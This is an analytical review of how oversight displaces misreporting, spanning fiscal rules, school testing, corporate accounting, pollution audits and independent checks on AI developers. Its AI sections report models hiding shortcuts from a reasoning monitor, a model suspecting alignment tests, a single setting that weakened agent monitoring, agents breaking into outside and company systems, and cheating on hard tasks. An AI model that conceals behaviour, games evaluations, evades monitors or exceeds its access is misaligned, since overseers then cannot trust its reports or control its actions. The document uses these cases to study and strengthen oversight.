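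Other innocent adjustments last much longer. Finland's public pension funds save in financial assets, so the government can run a surplus without paying off its debt. This helps explain why Finland's debt in 2003 was 64 points of GDP higher than its budget record implied, an even larger gap than Greece's. Reclassification can also add debt suddenly. Germany's debt rose from 74.4% to 83.2% of GDP between 2009 and 2010, largely because statisticians moved the institutions winding down two failed banks into the government's accounts.

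Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026) point out in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union* that researchers can also create a suspicious pattern by mistake. The adjustment is the change in debt minus the deficit. If researchers add the deficit instead, the adjustment in the earlier example becomes 7.3% of GDP rather than 1.5%. The incorrect figure includes twice the deficit, so it will look largest when deficits are largest.

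Alves and colleagues calculated adjustments both ways for 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2024. The faulty measure had a correlation of −0.77 with the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments), compared with −0.13 for the correct measure. For countries on the euro area's periphery, adjustments in 2008–2015 averaged 14.5% of GDP under the faulty measure and −0.5% under the correct one. The correct measure also did not predict weaker budgets in later years.

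This is a good reason to distrust claims that adjustments reveal large hidden risks, but it doesn't refute von Hagen and Wolff. They subtracted the deficit correctly and found large adjustments alongside small reported deficits, whereas the faulty method makes large adjustments coincide with large deficits. Using the correct measure and controlling for growth and inflation, Alves and colleagues find that an extra point of adjustment goes with a primary balance 0.14 points stronger in the same year, as one would expect if governments were hiding deficits. But the estimate turns slightly negative when they control for the previous year's economic conditions instead.

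Alves and colleagues compare debt-to-GDP ratios from one year to the next, so economic growth lowers the adjustment they measure. If debt is 60% of GDP and the economy grows by 4% in money terms, the ratio falls by 2.3 points even if the government neither borrows nor sells anything. They attribute their average adjustment of −2.4% of GDP to privatisations, other uses of financial assets and changes in valuation, but growth alone could explain most of it.

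### Debt in Germany's public companies

National totals can't show where hidden borrowing went. *State-Owned Enterprises, Fiscal Transparency, and the Circumvention of Fiscal Rules* (Heinemann and Nover, 2023) looked for it in the accounts of Germany's publicly owned companies. In 2009 Germany adopted a constitutional "debt brake", which required its 16 states to balance their budgets by 2020. The rule left out most public companies, so a state could in principle move spending into a company or take money out of one. For instance, a town might sell its street lights to the local utility and then pay the utility for lighting.

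Some states had much further to go than others, so Heinemann and Nover could compare them. As the deadline approached, public companies in the states under more pressure took on more debt and lost more equity and reserves than those in other states, though their profitability did not differ. The number of companies owned by state governments also rose by 54% between 2008 and 2019, but this is weaker evidence because states may have created companies to run services more flexibly.

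The debt brake does not cover municipalities, but the sample included companies they own. States may have passed some of the pressure down by giving municipalities less money or more expensive duties. But Heinemann and Nover also cite a Swiss study by Burret and Feld, which found that cantonal rules had no such effect on municipal finances.

### Pupils who don't count

When a state judges schools by their pupils' test scores, a school can raise its average by teaching better or by removing weak pupils from the calculation. Florida introduced high-stakes reading and mathematics tests in 1996–97. The scores of pupils with most kinds of disability did not count towards a school's result, and school staff had some discretion over which pupils to classify that way.

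Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed pupils in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99, using 4.3 million yearly records. They compared each pupil's classification before and after the tests began. Without allowing for existing trends, they estimated that the tests raised the chance of a test-exempt label by 5.6 percentage points, more than half the average rate. When they included a time trend, the estimate fell to about 1 point for better-off pupils and 5 points for pupils poor enough to receive free school lunches.

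These estimates may still be too high. The share of all pupils with an exempt label rose by only about 2 points, from an average of 8.0% in the five years before the tests to 9.9% in the three years after. Among poor pupils it rose by about 2.4 points.

The timing of the changes is more persuasive. Scores first had consequences in fourth grade. Among poor pupils who had no disability label in third grade, the share who received an exempt label the following year rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. The share did not change significantly in the other elementary grades that Figlio and Getzler examined, or among better-off pupils in any of them. Schools also became more likely to move low-scoring pupils who already had a disability label from a tested category to an exempt one. A developer that relabelled a control incident as a prompt injection would be doing something close to this.

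Texas provides a sharper test because its rules gave the same school different incentives for different groups of pupils. During the 1990s a school's rating depended on the separate pass rates of its white, Hispanic, Black and poor pupils, with each group counted only if it was large enough. If only the Hispanic pupils were below the required rate, a school could improve its rating by exempting a weak Hispanic pupil but not a weak white one.

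Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, compared groups within the same school and year, using 11,026 yearly observations of schools from 1995 to 1998. In their more demanding model, exemptions rose by 2.3 percentage points among Hispanic pupils and 3.9 among Black pupils in years when those groups held the school's rating back, or about 7% and 14% above the usual exemption rates. A general rise in special education can't explain these increases, because it would have affected the other groups too. Cullen and Reback call this a moderate amount of gaming.

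To estimate roughly how much this mattered, suppose a school has 100 Black pupils, exempts 27 of them, and 60% of the remaining 73 pass. If it exempts four more who would have failed, the pass rate rises by about 3.5 percentage points. Between 1994 and 1998, the average mathematics pass rate among Black pupils in Texas rose from 41% to 73%, so an increase in exemptions of this size would account for about a tenth of the gain. Repeated increases could account for more, although the overall exemption rate fell after 1995. Some of the remaining gain may come from teaching to the test rather than from better mathematics.

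Deming and colleagues (2016, *Education Next*) found that pupils in Texas schools at risk of the lowest rating became more likely to finish a four-year college and earned more at age 25. Higher-performing schools that were trying to win a favourable rating appear to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers, and their pupils were later less likely to have completed college and earned less. The same accountability system therefore seems to have produced real improvement at one threshold and displacement at another. Cullen and Reback, however, found no difference in exemptions between schools trying to escape a low rating and those seeking a high one, so the weakest schools may have gamed the ratings as much as the others while also improving their teaching.

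Not every study finds reclassification. Cullen and Reback cite a study by Hanushek and Raymond, who compared states over time and found no relationship between accountability policies and special education rates. State averages could hide changes in the relatively few schools near a threshold, but the finding limits how large the national effect could have been.

Texas later closed part of the gap. From 1999 it counted the scores of special education pupils who took the test, and a federal law then required schools to test at least 95% of pupils. This reduced the incentive to remove weak pupils from the count, but Figlio and Getzler warned that it would create new opportunities to manipulate the results. The federal law judged disabled pupils as a separate group, which had difficulty reaching the required pass rate, so a school could raise the group's rate by classifying capable pupils with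 mild dyslexia as disabled.

### Company profits after Sarbanes-Oxley

Stricter checks can also lead people to change what they do instead of how they report it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, and required executives to certify the financial statements. Before the Act, a manager could raise reported profit by adjusting accruals, the entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment. For example, the manager could assume that fewer customers would fail to pay their bills. A manager can also raise profit by postponing maintenance or cutting research, which auditors are less likely to question because the saving is real.

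Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined both methods in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*. An earlier version of the paper describes a sample of 8,157 US companies and 87,217 yearly observations from 1987 to 2005. For each industry and year, they estimated normal accruals from companies' sales growth, property and equipment, and treated any remainder as a possible sign of manipulation. Manipulation through accruals rose until 2002 and then fell significantly. Manipulation of real operations declined before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and rose afterwards.

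Cohen and colleagues found the same shift among companies that had barely met an important target, such as the previous year's profit or analysts' forecasts. These companies had the clearest reason to manipulate their results. Cohen and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of participants said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to reach a profit target.

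The Act applied across the country at about the same time, so there was no similar group of exempt US companies to compare against. The scandals themselves, or the changing economy, might have made managers more careful with accruals even without a new law. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) re-examined the results and had mixed success replicating the original paper. It supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some research design choices. It also found that substitution between accrual and real earnings management was weaker after the Act, and cautioned against assuming that companies always replace one with the other.

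A company that cuts research to reach a profit target makes itself less valuable, but the profit it reports is accurate, unlike a profit inflated with invented sales. Similarly, if an AI developer lowered its incident count by giving up useful safety tests, an auditor who checked its list of incidents would find nothing wrong.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

US air quality rules allow an unusually clean comparison between checked and unchecked periods. Some official monitors record particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. The monitored day falls on a different day of the week each time, so differences between weekdays and weekends largely cancel out.

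*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials helped coordinate the reductions.

If pollution is 100 units on each of five unmonitored days and 98.4 on the monitored one, the true average is 99.7, so the official average is about 1.3% too low. That error is small for most purposes, but it could make an area just above the limit appear to comply. This case also differs from the movement of debt into public companies, because Zou attributes the gap to a temporary reduction on monitored days, not to extra pollution on the others. Total pollution therefore probably fell slightly.

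### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the English health service set maximum waiting times for planned treatment. It published hospital ratings, and managers who missed important targets could lose their jobs. Scotland had a similar public health service but didn't enforce targets in the same way, so researchers could compare the two.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, found that the targets reduced waiting times in England. They also looked for the damage that theories of diverted effort predict, including less activity in parts of the service the government monitored less closely and worse health among patients leaving hospital, but found no clear sign of either. The targets seem to have produced a real improvement, at least on average, perhaps because almost everyone in the service agreed that waits were too long.

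Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from official inquiries into particular hospitals. Nine trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. About a million people were waiting for treatment in England at the time, so this was roughly 0.6% of the list. The true share may be higher, since some alterations may not have been discovered.

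The worst case involved an eye hospital that met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. These delays and cancellations caused at least 25 patients to lose some of their sight over two years. A national study of average outcomes could easily miss harm to 25 patients, so this case is compatible with the findings of Propper and colleagues. It also shows why the number of displaced cases can be a poor measure of harm. If a developer moved only two events from an audited category to an unaudited one, the displacement rate would be low even if those were the two most dangerous events.

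### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

The closest AI example is in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), which describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning might have concluded that the model's behaviour had improved.

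These figures don't give a displacement rate, because one measures how often the model discussed shortcuts and the other measures how often it didn't mention taking them. Google warns that the fall in open discussion did not mean the model took fewer shortcuts. It cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

This example involves a model in training, not an organisation reporting figures. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so concealment could increase without anyone choosing it. A company has lawyers, employees who might object and a reputation to protect, which may make it more or less willing to hide things. The example is still useful because it had no threshold. Each visible shortcut carried a penalty, and the model could avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Displacement can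 therefore happen under a steady penalty if hiding the behaviour is an easy alternative to stopping it.

### How much moved in each case

The table compares the cases. "Target" means the reporter gained mainly by reaching a particular threshold, and "steady" means each further improvement brought a reward or avoided a penalty.

| Case | What someone checked | Where the problem could move | Displacement | Incentive |
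|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU governments from 1998 | Annual deficit | Borrowing outside the deficit | Partial, and greater near the 3% limit | Target |
| German states before 2020 | State budget | Public companies | Some, but the share is unknown | Target |
| Florida schools | Scores of pupils who counted | Test-exempt disability labels | Partial, mostly among poor pupils | Mainly target |
| Texas schools | Pass rates by group | Exemptions | Partial and moderate | Target |
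| US companies after 2002 | Accounting entries | Research, maintenance and other operations | Probably partial; later work found weaker substitution | Both |
| US air quality | Pollution on scheduled days | Other days | No sign that pollution moved, but the official figure was too low | Target |
| English hospitals | Waiting times | Follow-up care and altered records | None clear on average; serious in some hospitals | Target |
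| Google's training run | Shortcuts discussed in reasoning | Shortcuts left unmentioned | Some, but the share is unknown | Steady |

None of these studies demonstrates full displacement, in which everything that left the checked category reappeared elsewhere. Most found some movement, so a checked figure is incomplete on its own. But researchers tend to study systems where they already suspect gaming, so displacement may be less common than it appears from the table.

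The estimates also measure different things. Von Hagen and Wolff's figure of 0.25 is the share of each extra point of adjustment that replaced reported deficit, not the share of the improvement in deficits that was fake. Other figures in their paper allow a crude estimate of that second share. After 1998, the amount that governments added to their debt each year, apart from adjustments, fell by almost 3% of GDP. Among governments whose debt rose by more than 3% of GDP in a year, average adjustments increased from 2.19% to 2.99%. If the Pact caused both changes, about a quarter of the improvement (0.8/3) moved outside the deficit. The share would be higher if lower interest rates or stronger growth caused some of the improvement, and lower if some of the increase in adjustments was innocent.

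Nearly all the cases involve a target, so they can't show whether steady rewards generally cause less displacement. They are more informative about targets. In the European data, hiding was concentrated among governments near the deficit limit, and Texas schools exempted more pupils in the groups that held back their ratings. This suggests that AI regulators should worry most about a developer whose model is just below a danger threshold or whose incident is just below the level that requires a report.

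Profit reporting at US companies comes closest to combining both incentives. Managers want to meet analysts' forecasts, which are targets, but those who own stock options also gain more the higher the share price rises. Cohen and colleagues found that managers with more unexercised options tended to inflate profits through accruals, while new option grants were associated with less overstatement. This is probably because the share price on the day of the grant usually sets the price a manager will later pay for the shares, so the manager benefits from a low price that day. The same manager may therefore want to overstate profits in one year and understate them in another, much as a developer's preferred capability score may depend on the audience.

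### The missing study of AI reporting

No published study appears to have measured whether reporting standards lead AI developers to shift misreporting into categories nobody checks. Existing comparisons of model reports show which details developers leave out, but not whether a standard caused such a shift. Incident databases can't show this either, because most of their entries come from news reports rather than developers' complete records.

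A useful study would need records from before and after a definition took effect, including both events that meet the definition and events that don't. Three US agencies defined control incidents in October 2026, and reporting laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Developers' logs from before these changes could serve as a baseline if the companies keep them. An outside team could take random samples from both periods and classify the events without seeing the developers' labels.

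Suppose the team finds 100 control incidents in each period. In the earlier period, the developer left 30 off its list and filed another 10 as near misses. In the later period, the developer left off only 5 but filed 22 as near misses. Total misreporting fell from 40 to 27. Omissions fell by 25 and false near misses rose by 12, so the displacement rate was 48%. The published figures would show only that the developer reported 73 control incidents instead of 60, and a reader might conclude that its models had become more dangerous.

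## What changes when someone independent checks the figures

A study like that depends on an outside team with no reason to please the developer. Most auditors have such a reason, because the company under review usually chooses and pays them, and may hire someone else if they report a problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the company no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

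### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to file a yearly audit with the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the usual system, the plant hires a certified auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures air and water pollution. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping the measurements.

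The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Just before the 2009 audits, the researchers took a provisional list of 633 plants and randomly assigned half of those in each region to a new system. They then dropped the plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. This left 233 plants under the new system and 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

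- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

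Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, which showed how bad the usual audits were. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of the old-system plants met it, and put 73% in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The repeat measurements found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

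The auditors seem to have invented readings that were good enough to pass without attracting attention. If the plants had really controlled their pollution just well enough to pass, the repeat measurements would have bunched below the limit too, and they didn't. The auditors even reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a figure just below the limit than to measure a low one.

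Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Better auditors taking the new jobs can't explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a new-system plant than at an old-system one.

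Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of old-system plants, with a standard error of 0.10. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty old-system plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed what plants did mainly where the Board was likely to act on them.

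The final survey also checked for some ways plants could have got around the stricter audits. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, so the researchers measured pollution whether or not a plant had filed. Plants could also have diluted their wastewater, but that would have increased its volume, which did not change. The survey covered the same pollutants as the audits, so it couldn't show whether plants had moved waste into forms that nobody measured.

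### Why the package can't be taken apart

All four changes applied to every plant in the new system, so the experiment shows only their combined effect. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, which is too few plants per group for useful estimates.

Two findings give clues about the separate effects. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, when reported pollution at new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to old-system plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that old-system auditors became more accurate soon after the colleges rechecked one of their plants.

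Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep a higher fee, or share it with the plant, and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecking. Even with random assignment, the old price wouldn't have covered the measurements. Gujarat is therefore not evidence that it would work to make AI developers change auditors every few years while letting them keep choosing and paying them, especially since Gujarat's old system already had a rotation rule.

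The researchers estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade if the people repeating the measurements started colluding with the auditors.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Another way to prevent false reports is to reduce the role of the person reporting. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) studied China's switch to automatic air monitors, which send readings directly to the central government. Before the switch, local officials handled the data and had an interest in reporting clean air. Cities switched on different dates, so the researchers could compare reported pollution just before and after each switch.

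Reported concentrations of coarse particles rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher, while satellite data showed no matching jump in pollution. If the new figures are right, the old ones were about 26% too low on average (1 − 1/1.35). Some of the gap may have come from poor equipment and methods instead of tampering, and the size of the jump doesn't show how much each contributed. The error probably affected people's decisions, because online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch.

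A regulator that began counting AI incidents directly from developers' logs should expect a similar jump in the reported total, and would need to run the old and new counts side by side for a while. But automation doesn't prevent all tampering. In 2017 a Chinese court convicted environmental officials in Xi'an who had stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors.

### What AI evaluators can see

AI developers still mostly decide whether to invite an evaluator, which one, and when. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. New laws won't necessarily change this. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have a third party independently audit their compliance each year, but the developers hire the auditor themselves, much as plants did in Gujarat.

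An auditor in Gujarat could at least take a sample from a chimney, but an AI evaluator depends on the developer for almost everything it sees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time to test it. With black-box access to the model, evaluators can only send it requests and read what it produces. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access covers all of the internal workings and lets evaluators train the model further.

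The paper combines these into three levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a model with much greater capabilities than the last. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a model whose release depends on the results. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, and the researchers think each level matches one of the code's definitions of that word. If so, two developers could both comply while one gave its evaluator far more access than the other. The time evaluators get also varies a lot. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

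Deeper access to a model can change how evaluators interpret a result. According to OpenAI, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples, compared with none in a control condition. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more confident in the result than the evidence justified.

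Embedded assessments go further by giving outsiders access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems, usually in its offices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could mislabel an agent's activity and make it much less likely to be monitored. An outsider testing the model remotely would have had little chance of finding this.

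### METR's six days at OpenAI

The embedded assessment of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face was more limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

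OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and provided another 1,196, some of them duplicates. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check was similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements, except that OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the investigators could not have detected activity missing from both.

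OpenAI also set the scope, which covered events only through July 13. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation, and its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

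OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained the main model. METR says it marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and editing. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell what a team with a legal right to return would have written differently.

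### What METR found in companies' risk reports

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", which would run without the company's knowledge or permission. All four companies answered the same detailed questionnaire, which is a step towards a common method, but METR tested the monitoring from inside only at Anthropic. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary page, lists 44 misalignment incidents from METR's analysis. It reports as a core finding that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. It also reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating, so a capability score that counted all of them would be too high.

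The four companies let METR publish without needing their approval, but METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. It states that none of the unmarked omissions was important to its conclusions. Readers still don't know whether the missing context would have changed their own conclusions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason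 for agreeing with Anthropic would weaken as models became more capable.

The reviewers had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the omissions, but the omissions still made its safeguards look better. An outsider who checked only the public report could have confirmed that every statement in it was true without seeing the evidence that made the reviewers doubt the monitoring.

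The review was also a limited audit. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its figures against the logs. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. A company's right to veto makes a series of published reviews harder to interpret, even if the company never uses it. If four out of ten reviews were unfavourable and the company blocked two of them, the public would see two unfavourable reviews out of eight.

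Anthropic has since given evaluators better terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 the company announced it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and would have no veto over their published analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for their ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show whether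 better access led to the more critical finding.

The table compares these checks with the audits in Gujarat.

| Check | Who chose the checker | Who paid | What the checker saw | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on dates arranged in advance | Pay for favourable readings |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The same, with unannounced repeat measurements | No longer choose or pay the auditor |
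| METR at OpenAI, August | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of models | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and some staff | Redact non-public information |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic | No fee under METR's usual policy | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto; it did neither |
| METR on automated research, November | Anthropic | No fee under METR's usual policy | The internal report and other non-public data | Redact, though METR could disclose this |

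### Security, cost and expertise

Developers reasonably worry that an evaluator who learns how they train their models could pass this on to a competitor, even by accident. Working on site reduces the risk because the material can stay on the company's computers. In US patent cases, the other side's experts similarly read source code on the owner's secured machines and can't take copies away. Developers could also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. But a company that controls evaluators' notes too tightly in the name of security can also control what they report.

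Inviting evaluators also carries legal risks. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems. While assessments remain voluntary, developers that invite evaluators create documents that may be used against them, which puts them at a disadvantage to developers that refuse. Requiring every developer to accept assessments would remove this disadvantage.

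Cost is a weaker objection. METR's six-day investigation involved around $400,000 worth of model use, but OpenAI said the incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Routine checks can also rely on samples. If a developer has misfiled 10% of the events it flagged, a random sample of 400 will usually estimate that share to within three percentage points, whether the full list has ten thousand events or ten million. Random samples are much worse at finding rare events that nobody has flagged. In July, Anthropic found one intrusion per 23,500 runs. At that rate, a sample of 400 runs would have a 98% chance of containing none.

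A shortage of experts is harder to overcome. METR's team had far too many transcripts to read, so it relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the team missed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had been deceptive. Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, but few organisations can do this work for frontier AI.

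Auditors in Gujarat also had a legal limit and a standard way to measure pollution. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a good objection to certifying a model as safe, but it applies less to incident counts, because an outsider can check whether a model entered a system without permission and whether the developer recorded it.

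### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and says that rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. This seems too harsh a description of METR's work so far, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and found real flaws in the company's monitoring. But Gyges is right that Anthropic holds the power, because METR can keep checking only while the company lets it.

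Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, warn that staff may hold back information because of legal worries or pressure within the company, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. An evaluator with full access to a developer's documents could then still miss a problem that staff know about.

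Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make them look bad, and evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Evaluators would also disclose conflicts of interest and avoid payments that depend on the result.

These terms would help, but a developer could still end a voluntary arrangement. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when plants could no longer choose or pay them, which is a reason not to rely on evaluators' good character. A law could give AI evaluators a right of access that developers can't withdraw, much as EU governments strengthened Eurostat's powers in 2010. A levy on all developers could fund their work. Once there are enough qualified evaluators, they could be assigned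 to developers at random.
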